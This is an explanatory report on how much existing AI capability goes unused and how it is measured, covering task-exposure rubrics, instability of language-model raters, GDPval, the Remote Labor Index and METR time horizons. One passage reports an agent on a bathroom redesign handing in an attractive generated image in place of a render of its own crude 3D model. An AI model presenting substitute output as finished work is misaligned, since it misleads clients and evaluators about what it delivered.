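# How much AI capability is available but unused, and how well can it be measured?

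## What exactly is being estimated?

Unused AI capability is work that existing AI models could do or speed up, but that people and firms do not yet use them for. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They read and write text and code, and increasingly operate other software. AI companies release new versions every few months, while the organisations that might use them change more slowly and at different speeds. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI's abilities and risks, but many other sectors face substantial obstacles. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise or money to connect AI to their systems.

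Researchers estimate the size of this stock by subtraction:

*unused capability = potential − use*

Potential is the work that existing, accessible models could speed up or do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Use is the work that people or firms actually do with AI, which researchers measure with surveys or AI companies' usage logs. The gap between the two depends on four choices: which models count as available, what help they get, how good the result has to be, and whether one counts tasks, hours, wages or output. Two researchers who choose differently can report very different gaps for the same office in the same week without either being wrong.

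The vocabulary is unsettled too. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. "Deployment overhang" is a more exact term for unused capability that could enter use without a better model. Both differ from an older idea about computer chips that are available before the software to exploit them. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, describes a world in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody writes the software for them. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* covers the similar case of a new algorithm that uses existing computing power far more efficiently than earlier ones. In a deployment overhang, the model already exists, but users may lack a data connection, staff training or just the habit of using it. A large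 deployment overhang can coincide with a shortage of chips, which would limit how fast the unused capability enters use.

The size of the stock of unused capability matters for AI safety because it affects what a pause in AI development would achieve. A pause would nearly freeze AI's effects on the economy if today's models had little work left to take on, but if the stock is large, those effects could keep growing without any new models as more firms put existing ones to use. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an early and widely used study of which jobs language models could affect, predicted that the economic effect would grow "even if we halt the development of new capabilities today". It is harder to predict how fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether deployment gaps will close quickly or persist. Rules written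 for rapid deployment may come too early, while rules that assume slow adoption may prove too weak.

### A 40-hour week

An office worker might spend 10 hours a week drafting documents, 10 hours analysing figures and 20 hours with people in person. A chatbot would halve the drafting time, saving 5 hours. If the employer linked the model to company data, it would also cut analysis time by a quarter, saving another 2.5 hours. Neither use would save time on the in-person work, so the potential saving is 7.5 hours a week.

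The worker currently uses AI for 40% of the drafting. That work used to take 4 hours and now takes 2, so AI saves 2 hours, and another 5.5 hours of potential savings go unused.

| Work | Hours | AI could save | AI saves now | Unused | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | More use of a chatbot |
| Analysis | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | A link to company data |
| In person | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
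| Total | 40 | 7.5 | 2 | 5.5 | |

The total combines two kinds of savings. The worker could save the 3 drafting hours tomorrow with software they already have. Saving the 2.5 hours of analysis would require someone to approve access to the data, pay for the connection and maintain it, and the employer might reasonably decide that the time saved does not justify the cost.

The gap also does not measure how fast people are adopting AI. Suppose a new model cuts drafting time by three quarters instead of half, and the worker now uses AI for 60% of the drafting. The potential saving rises to 10 hours and the actual saving more than doubles to 4.5 hours, but the gap is still 5.5 hours.

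### Tasks, hours and the standard of work

Many estimates of potential start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists roughly 19,000 work tasks by occupation. Examples include setting up and monitoring ventilators (acute care nurses) and sending e-mail confirmations to customers (online merchants). Researchers, or language models following written instructions, judge whether AI could help with each task. The researchers then add up the results for an occupation or the whole economy.

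An occupation's measured exposure to AI depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. Massage therapists look highly exposed under the method of Eloundou and colleagues because 44% of their tasks qualify, including writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere. But Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* that those tasks fill only 16% of a massage therapist's working time. They took the frequency of each task from O\*NET's surveys of workers. To estimate durations, they asked a language model which task takes longer in each of many pairs, then solved for durations that fit those rankings and added up to a normal working day. Counting hours instead of tasks lowered measured exposure for most occupations, raised it for the most exposed, and changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked highest. The hours are themselves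 estimates, based partly on a language model's judgments, though the researchers checked them against data from workers in several occupations.

The same thing happens with the office worker. AI could help with two of the worker's three kinds of work and currently helps with one. By hours, the unused amount is just under 14% of the week. If a survey's only question were "Do you use AI at work?", the worker would answer yes and the gap would not show up. At $40 an hour, the unused time comes to $220 a week in wages. The extra output the firm could get from that time might be worth more, or close to nothing if every document then waits two weeks for approval. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar point in a June 2026 talk. Microsoft's write-up, *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*, reports his warning that a lot of AI-generated activity is not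 necessarily valuable activity.

Researchers also differ in the quality they require. Eloundou and colleagues required equivalent quality, meaning that the person who receives the result would not notice or care that an AI had helped. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) contrasts two results from 2025. In one, AI beat human experts more than half the time in certain occupations. In the other, AI agents could automate less than 3% of a set of complex freelance projects. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the gap is still instructive because winning a comparison on a piece of work is a different requirement from completing a whole commission.

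A stricter standard can reduce potential even if the model stays the same. If the office worker's drafts went to a regulator, and checking them used up 2 of the 5 hours that AI could save on drafting, potential would fall from 7.5 hours to 5.5. The time saved at present would fall to 1.2 hours, leaving 4.3 hours unused.

### Four nested amounts

Exposure is an estimate of whether, or how far, AI could shorten the time a task takes. The rubric in *GPTs are GPTs* sets the threshold at half. A task has direct exposure if a chatbot alone could cut the time by at least 50% at equal quality. It falls into a separate class if the chatbot alone could not do so but additional software built on the model could. Eloundou and colleagues put about 15% of US work tasks in the direct class, and between 47% and 56% in the two classes together. Their preferred measure gives half weight to tasks that need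 extra software, as an allowance for the investment involved:

*exposure = direct share + 0.5 × share needing added software*

This measure counts work above a threshold, so it does not translate directly into time saved. The office worker's drafting only just meets the threshold, so all 10 hours count as exposed, although AI would save only 5. AI would also save a quarter of the time the worker spends on analysis, but that is below the threshold, so the potential saving of 2.5 hours is not counted. Exposure is 25% of the week, while the possible saving is just under 19%.

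The rubric also groups tools that a firm could buy today with tools that nobody has built yet. That difference matters for estimating unused capability, so it is better to separate four amounts, each including the one before it: what a released chatbot can do now, what it could do with existing tools and scaffolds, what it could do after complementary investment, and what unreleased models inside AI companies could do.

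Anyone with an account and a browser can use a released chatbot. Getting more out of the same model takes elicitation, which means improving a fixed model's performance through prompting, tools, more computation at run time or light further training. Much of this relies on a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model generates a step, such as opening a file, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the job is finished or has failed. *GPTs are GPTs* gives an example of a very simple tool. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had no access to the current time, but "it's easy enough to give it a watch".

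Complementary investment is the data access, software links, training and reorganisation a firm needs before it can benefit from AI. It is slower and more expensive than elicitation, and Scott thinks firms will still have to deal with old systems and "plumbing" even when they have a better model. In the 40-hour week, a chatbot alone accounts for 5 hours of potential, existing tools add nothing because they can't reach the company's data, and linking that data brings the total to 7.5 hours.

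A task may not belong in the class a rater gave it. *GPTs are GPTs* rates authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as a task that a language model alone could speed up. When Anthropic compared those ratings with its usage records, it had not observed Claude doing this task. Anthropic thought the rating was sound in theory, and named legal constraints, specific software requirements and human verification among the hurdles that can keep use below potential. A refill would probably need a connection to patient records and a legally valid sign-off, which would put it among the tasks that require investment. The ratings can also be too low, because they reflect the models of early 2023, and a task that no model could speed up then may be easy for one now.

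### Models that nobody outside can use

AI companies train some models that they release late, to only a few users, or not at all. Anthropic began using the first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post that criticised the delay. In August the company described another system, "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that some staff at both companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely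 released.

Estimates of unused capability normally leave such models out, partly because outsiders know little about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that policymakers and the public have little visibility into the models companies use internally. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is also unclear whether companies assess internal systems as they assess released ones. Charnock and colleagues do cite Anthropic's statement that its staff saw a fourfold mean productivity gain from a preview version of Mythos, but a gain at one AI company is weak evidence of what to expect for drafting and analysis at an insurer.

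The other reason would hold even if the companies published everything. The estimate concerns work that people and firms could give to AI but have not. An insurer cannot use a model that its maker keeps in-house, however much training or integration it does. That capability is withheld rather than neglected, and the decision to release it belongs to the maker, not the insurer.

Whether a capability is available sometimes depends on the user. Some models go to a limited number of outside partners before any public release. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first reserve the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A bank's security team might then have access to those capabilities only if the bank was one of the testers. Availability can also depend on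 the user's own rules. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company might have to run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. Epoch AI estimates in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

Epoch AI warns that its figure probably understates the true lag whenever the leading companies hold back stronger models. Estimates of unused capability have the same bias if they are meant to cover everything AI can do anywhere. They are right to exclude those models if they measure only what the public could use, but they can go out of date in a day because releasing a stronger model increases the capability available before anyone's work has changed.

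## How much work do task-exposure studies say current models could do?

Nobody has tested a model on every job in an economy. To get a figure for potential that covers all of them, researchers rate written descriptions of tasks instead. They start from a list such as O\*NET's, judge how much time AI could save on each task, and combine the judgements into a score for each occupation:

*occupation's exposure = sum of (task's share of the job × task's score)*

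The shares can come from surveys of how often workers do each task, from a language model's guesses about hours, or from a rule of thumb. Eloundou and colleagues used a rule of thumb in 2023, giving tasks that O\*NET labels "core" twice the weight of those labeled "supplemental". They admit that ignoring how much a task matters to the job gives some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

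How occupation scores are combined into a national figure matters just as much. The office workers described earlier each score 0.25, because they spend a quarter of their week on drafting that a chatbot could do in half the time. A country with a million of them would have exposed work equivalent to 250,000 full-time jobs. But many published figures are counts of workers in occupations that score above 0.5, and here that count would be zero. If drafting filled 21 hours of their 40-hour week, the average score would roughly double, while the count would rise to a million.

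Weighting by wages gives a higher figure than weighting by workers because better-paid work tends to score higher. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used GPT-4's 2023 ratings to calculate an average exposure of 0.177 for the lowest-paid fifth of US workers and 0.498 for the highest-paid fifth. Exposure varies even more between occupation groups. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of Eloundou and colleagues by group and got 0.069 for construction and extraction jobs and 0.741 for computer and mathematical jobs.

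### The 2023 rubric

Eloundou and colleagues told raters to imagine a worker of average expertise who had a laptop and the most powerful OpenAI language model. The model could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the worker pasted it in. Raters then put each task into one of four classes.

| Class | Condition | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Repairing equipment after an inspection | 0 |
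| E1, direct exposure | A chat interface alone can halve the time | Writing or editing text and code, translating, summarising a medium-length document | 1 |
| E2, added software | The model alone may not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would | Searching a company's own documents, fetching current facts from the internet | 0.5 |
| E3, images | The model would save significant time together with a system that reads and creates images | Reading text from PDFs, editing digital images | 0.5 |

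Eloundou and colleagues combined E2 and E3 in all their analyses. They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They picked it because raters would find it easy to interpret, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

The E2 class can be generous. One worked example for raters puts negotiating purchases or contracts there, on the grounds that each side could write down its point of view and have a language model resolve the dispute. The example includes the caveat that many people would have to agree to work this way.

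People and GPT-4 both applied the rubric. The human raters were the authors and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. They mostly rated O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general than tasks, often without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. This made rating harder, because "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing a cheque and an online merchant e-mailing a receipt. GPT-4 rated each of 19,265 tasks together with its occupation. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would require people who do the jobs. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), the International Labour Organization's index comes closer to that, with experts reviewing workers' own assessments of tasks and a model trained on the results then rating the rest.

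The best-known results give half weight to tasks that need added software. On that measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. In the human ratings, the share of workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed was only 3% when tasks that need added software were excluded, and 49% when they counted fully. Eloundou and colleagues reported a similar gap in a later version of the study: 1.8% of jobs had more than half their tasks exposed when workers had only a simple interface, and just over 46% did when software built around the model was included. Most of the potential in these figures therefore depends on software that somebody would have to build, buy or connect.

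Human and GPT-4 raters agreed closely on how many tasks were directly exposed (15% and 14%), but much less on which ones. They gave the same answer on direct exposure for 80.8% of tasks, though two raters who each picked 15% of tasks at random would agree on about three-quarters, mostly tasks that neither had picked. The correlation between the two sets of direct ratings was only 0.22, so the 15% is better evidence about the total than about any particular task. The correlation rose to 0.59 with the half weight, probably because people and GPT-4 find it easier to agree that a task involves no physical work than that a chatbot alone can halve the time.

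These ratings are judgements about the models of early 2023. OpenAI's public tools still ran on GPT-3.5 when the rating took place, although an early GPT-4 did some of the rating and influenced what the authors thought possible. In the E2 examples, summarising a document of more than 2,000 words and looking something up on the internet both counted as needing extra software, but released chatbots now do both. Analysts still use the scores. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced them through studies published between 2024 and 2026 and found that those studies often left out the original authors' caveats.

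### Simulating the worker

A rubric labels a task without recording how the time would be saved. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to record this by having a language model play a worker being interviewed by a labour economist. The simulated worker invents an employer and some years of experience, describes the task in more detail, and splits it into steps with a time for each. It then sees a prompt that such a worker might send to a chatbot and a model's actual reply, and goes back through the steps to estimate how many minutes a chatbot of that quality would save. Wan and colleagues ran the process three times per task and took the median.

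For one programming task, the simulated worker listed eight steps. Talking to the product manager to clarify the requirements took 30 minutes, of which a chatbot would save 10. It would save 25 of the 45 minutes spent outlining the core algorithm, and 8 of the 25 minutes spent in a review meeting with other engineers. Over all eight steps, it would save 115 of the 290 minutes, or about 40%, before Wan and colleagues drop steps that do not really belong to the task. They count a task as exposed if AI could save at least 25% of the time, so a 40% saving would qualify, though it would not under the 2023 threshold.

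On that definition, at least half of the tasks are exposed in 46.6% of occupations. They also applied a rubric that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger had updated for current models, and got 68.7%. Both figures cover 857 occupations and give each the same weight, regardless of how many people work in it. They are not comparable with the 19% from 2023, which is a share of workers and requires a larger saving.

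For the restaurant host's task of taking and recording dining reservations, the updated rubric gave a time saving of 80–100%, while the simulation gave 0–25%. In the simulation, a host keeps a waiting list and phones people when a table comes free, and each call takes several minutes. A chatbot in a browser window cannot make the calls or see the list. It would save a lot of time only if someone connected it to the booking system.

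Suppose a host spends an hour per shift on reservations: 40 minutes talking to guests and entering bookings, 15 minutes calling people on the waiting list and 5 minutes writing confirmations. A chatbot that halves the writing time saves two and a half minutes, or 4%. A system that answers the phone, enters the booking and texts the next guest might save 50 minutes, or 83%. Both estimates can be right, because the first is for a chatbot the host could use today and the second is for a system the restaurant would have to invest in. The 2023 rubric's treatment of dining reservations falls between the two. It puts the activity in E2, with a note that booking software such as Resy already automates it and that it is unclear what a language model would add.

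Any estimate of the time AI could save depends on what the worker uses today. AI would save little time on bookings at a restaurant that already takes most of them online, and much more at one that writes them in a book. But ordinary booking software would also save the second restaurant much of that time, so only part of the saving would be due to AI.

Wan and colleagues had a language model sort the simulation's reasons for small savings. Physical work was the most common reason. After the limits inherent to chatbots, the main obstacles were private data that workers may not paste into a chatbot and proprietary software that the chatbot cannot reach. The need for live interaction or real-time monitoring also limited savings on many tasks. Large savings usually came from drafting reports, writing messages and generating code.

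An estimate of unused capability should treat these obstacles differently. A language model can't lift a patient however well it is integrated, so that work is outside its potential. A privacy rule or a closed database blocks use today, but a firm could often get past it with an approved system and a data connection. A rubric that rates both kinds of task E0 doesn't distinguish between them.

Showing the working makes mistakes easier to spot, but the results are still estimates rather than measurements. A language model supplies both the original time for each step and the time saved, so it is estimating how useful systems like itself are. Wan and colleagues think the simulation comes closer to what current models can do because it uses real model output. That is plausible, but its figure may also be lower because prompting a model to list every step produces more reasons why something would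 not work.

The simulation also covers only chatbots. An agent that can operate the booking software through the host's own account would overcome some of the obstacles without any special integration. For late 2026, 46.6% is therefore a better guide to what workers could do with a chatbot than to everything released models can do. Even counting only what chatbots can do, Wan and colleagues found many exposed tasks for which people seldom use Claude.

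The two methods also give different results for which jobs AI would help most. At the 25% threshold, exposure under both methods correlates with how important reading and writing are in a job. At the 50% threshold, programming becomes the best predictor of exposure under the rubric, with a correlation of 0.52, but has almost no correlation with exposure under the simulation (0.09). Claims that AI could speed up a job somewhat therefore depend less on the method than claims that it could halve the time.

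### Changing the rater

Rating 19,000 tasks by hand is slow, so most recent studies have used language models. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and the same tasks to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and agreement between models on a task's label was as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model put 3% of occupations in the high-risk group and another put 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them as much less so.

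In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at where such differences come from. They took 44 activities from a survey of British workers, such as writing long documents or using physical strength, and paired each one with each of 25 broad occupation groups. Nine models from three companies rated all 1,100 combinations. Each model spread probabilities over four classes instead of picking one. The classes were similar to those of the 2023 rubric, but the required saving was 25% instead of 50%. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important each surveyed worker said the activity was in their job.

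The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. The average scores ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46. Most of the spread in the shares comes from the cut-off, since a small shift in the average can move many jobs across it. Changing the required saving had a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, while the order of the jobs barely changed.

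The nine models largely agreed on that order, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. All nine put physical strength and stamina at the bottom of the 44 activities. Running the same model again changed the ranking little. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, and replacing one version of Gemini with another changed the ranking about as much as switching to a different company's model. A researcher who reruns an old study with the newest model can therefore get a different result even if the work hasn't changed.

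Yin is more pessimistic about rankings and says the models' lists of the most exposed jobs barely correlate. The study designs probably explain part of the difference. Broad activities are fairly easy to rank, because almost any rater will put writing above lifting, but it is harder to give a single label to each of thousands of specific tasks, many of which mix the two. Lund and colleagues point out that the models in Yin's study disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work.

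AI models can agree more closely when they are asked a different question. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). The occupation scores from two other models each correlated at about 0.97 with the main rater's, and the three models' averages ranged only from 29 to 33 out of 100. So some of the instability in exposure ratings may come from the 2023 rubric, which leaves each rater to imagine what software somebody could build.

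Agreement between models would still not show that their ratings were correct. Henseke and colleagues found that averaging nine raters makes the ranking much more reliable, but averaging does not remove an error that all nine share. Language models could plausibly share such an error because they are trained on many of the same articles about what AI can do.

| Study | Rater | Saving required | Average exposure |
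|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | People | 50% | 0.30 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50% | 0.34 |
| Yin and colleagues | Three newer models | 50% | 0.14 to 0.51 |
| Henseke and colleagues | Nine models, British jobs | 25% | 0.29 to 0.46 |

### Giving the rater evidence

One remedy is to make the model consult evidence before it answers. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a collection of more than 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. For each of 18,796 O\*NET tasks, software retrieved the most relevant passages and gave them to three open-weight models, along with facts about the job such as how much of it happens face to face. The rubric kept the four classes but described a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software.

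Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, changed more than 20% of the labels without the evidence and less than 1.6% with it. Five people compared the two methods' labels in a sample of 200 cases where they differed, without seeing the models' reasoning. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of the cases, but the five were authors and members of their research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

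Mouchel and colleagues also treat their ratings' closer match to observed Claude use as a strength. This is weak evidence that the ratings measure potential correctly, because if people leave capability unused, a correct estimate of potential should be well above use. Lowering the estimate towards use would hide part of the gap.

In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026), the same team used seven open-weight models to separate these effects. Adding the evidence and requiring each task to be broken into parts lowered average exposure from 0.465 to 0.311 but did not consistently improve the ranking of tasks. Mouchel and colleagues then released two versions of the index, one adjusted to fit Claude usage. They recommend the unadjusted version for describing what AI can do.

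They also recalculated the number of exposed workers using different weights for tasks that need added software or image capabilities. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5, using the unadjusted version for 2026.

| Weight | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
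| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

Changing the weight alone moves the 2023 count from about 4% of workers to 57%. The right weight depends on whether the person using the figure wants to know what workers could do now or after an investment, so more evidence about AI can't settle it. At the usual weight of one half, the old and new ratings give nearly the same total, but in the new ratings a released system can speed up more work by itself, and much less work depends on extra software.

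### Which errors raise the estimate and which lower it

Counting software that does not exist yet inflates exposure estimates more than any other factor. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in the classes that need added software or vision, while the seven models with evidence put only 12% to 24% there. Some of the difference reflects real progress, since work that once needed a special tool now needs only a standard agent. But the new ratings also moved many tasks into the no-exposure class.

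Treating tasks as separate items can also inflate the total. Eloundou and colleagues warn that some tasks cannot start until others finish, and that a task list may leave out skills a job tacitly requires. Readers make a further error when they treat time spent on exposed tasks as time saved.

Ratings that predate agents, by contrast, understate what current models can do. When the ratings give no credit for added software, the number of exposed workers rises from 5.5 million under the 2023 ratings to 13.9 million under the 2026 ratings. The rubric, raters and evidence all changed too, so the increase doesn't cleanly measure progress, but it is consistent with systems now being able to browse and operate office software.

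The newer ratings may be too low for different reasons. The seven models that produced them are small by current standards, at 14 to 32 billion parameters, and were rating larger, more capable systems. News and research also cover office work far better than physical work, so a task may score low only because nobody has written about AI doing it. The adjustment to Claude usage lowers scores further. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21, perhaps partly because work done in specialised transcription software does not appear in Claude's logs, although paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

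A high threshold leaves out smaller savings. Fixed task lists also leave out some work. Lund and colleagues note that O\*NET has no separate category for the data workers whose work is used to train AI, and a list written before a technology arrives cannot include the tasks that technology creates.

These errors affect different parts of potential, so they do not cancel out. The 2023 figure for direct exposure is probably too low for the models of late 2026. A figure that fully counts tasks needing added software probably overstates what people could use now, because much of that work still requires a connection, a permission or a product that nobody has built.

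## What happens when experts grade the models' finished work?

An exposure rating is a guess about what a model could produce. Researchers can instead give the model a real assignment and have professionals in that field judge the result. A single comparison can take an expert over an hour, so the best-known tests grade a few hundred assignments rather than O\*NET's 19,000 tasks.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's test of this kind in *GDPval*. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked the occupations in each with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product.

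Experts graded 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Each expert read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled results. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beat or tied with the professional's. The blinding was imperfect, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

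Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original study, at 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored about 39%. Updated results put the top model at roughly 74%, but that score doesn't cover the models of late 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) has run some of those models on GDPval tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. The number of turns measures how efficiently a model works, not how often an expert would prefer the result.

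Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. When other experts reviewed a set of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their verdicts were that the work was unfit for use, including roughly 3% that it would be catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its results were losses unfit for use, including nearly 2% that would be catastrophic. The true shares could be higher, because nobody reviewed the wins in the same way.

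### Work a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, paying $41 on average for a copy of past work. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. The mean was 28.9 hours because a few took more than 100.

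An AI agent gets the brief and the input files and works alone. Trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring against detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

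The reported agreement between evaluators was above 94%. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because almost every project failed in the first round. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them.

The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that built the test with the company Scale AI, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement came from better scaffolds. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's published comparisons for Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% in November 2026. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Fable 5.2 counts towards potential as defined here because Anthropic has made it available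 to all users (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Failures are not always obvious. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator instead of a render of its own 3D model, which was crude and untextured. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this kind of inspection, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automated grading can help compare models even when it badly overstates how much work they can finish.

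A pass rate also leaves out what the attempts cost. The update capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5. At its 15.8% pass rate, a client who could not tell in advance which projects would succeed might spend up to about $950 on AI for each accepted project ($150 ÷ 0.158), compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. With the same cap and Fable 5.2's pass rate, the maximum would be about $360. Actual spending would be lower because many attempts cost less than the cap, but the client would also have to pay someone to check the results.

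### Why the two scores differ so widely

| | GDPval, graded tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 220 | 240 |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Common outputs | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | 3D models, designs, video, audio, data analysis |
| Success | An expert ranks it level with or above a professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is as good as a professional's |
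| Best score in the original study | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Newest best score | About 74% | 41.3% |

Task length probably explains only a small part of the difference. GDPval win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

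The kind of output probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work like writing, web search and administration, which many professions share and models already do well. Much of the freelance work requires an agent to operate graphical software and see whether the result looks right. Results also varied by file type within GDPval, where GPT-5 did best on plain text and Claude did best on every other type.

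The two tests also require different amounts of finished work. An expert may prefer a GDPval result that has a small flaw, but a freelance client needs the whole package to work. Suppose a project has five files and a model has a 47.6% chance of matching the professional on each. If the results were independent, the model would match the professional on all five only 2.4% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and many projects have fewer parts, but the example shows how a model could do well on single pieces and almost never deliver a complete job.

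Both tests give the model most of the context it needs. GDPval requests often explain how to approach the problem, where to find data in the files and how to format the result. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a version without such details, in which prompts averaged 42% of their original length. GPT-5 did worse on this version because it struggled to work out what the task required.

Staff at the research group Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving models 11 tasks from their own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and requiring them to gather the context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the scoring rubric. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate Epoch's work. The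 65% is a share of rubric points, not of tasks finished. A research article with sound analysis and a misleading chart might earn most of the points and still need a person to fix it before publication.

### Time horizons

In software work, length does predict failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the non-profit evaluator METR updates as it tests new models, uses this to summarise a model's ability in one number. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve:

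*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. An 80% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

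The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's shortform*, a forum post about the result, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two points determine the rest of the curve.

| Human time for the task | Chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
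| 8 hours | 26% |

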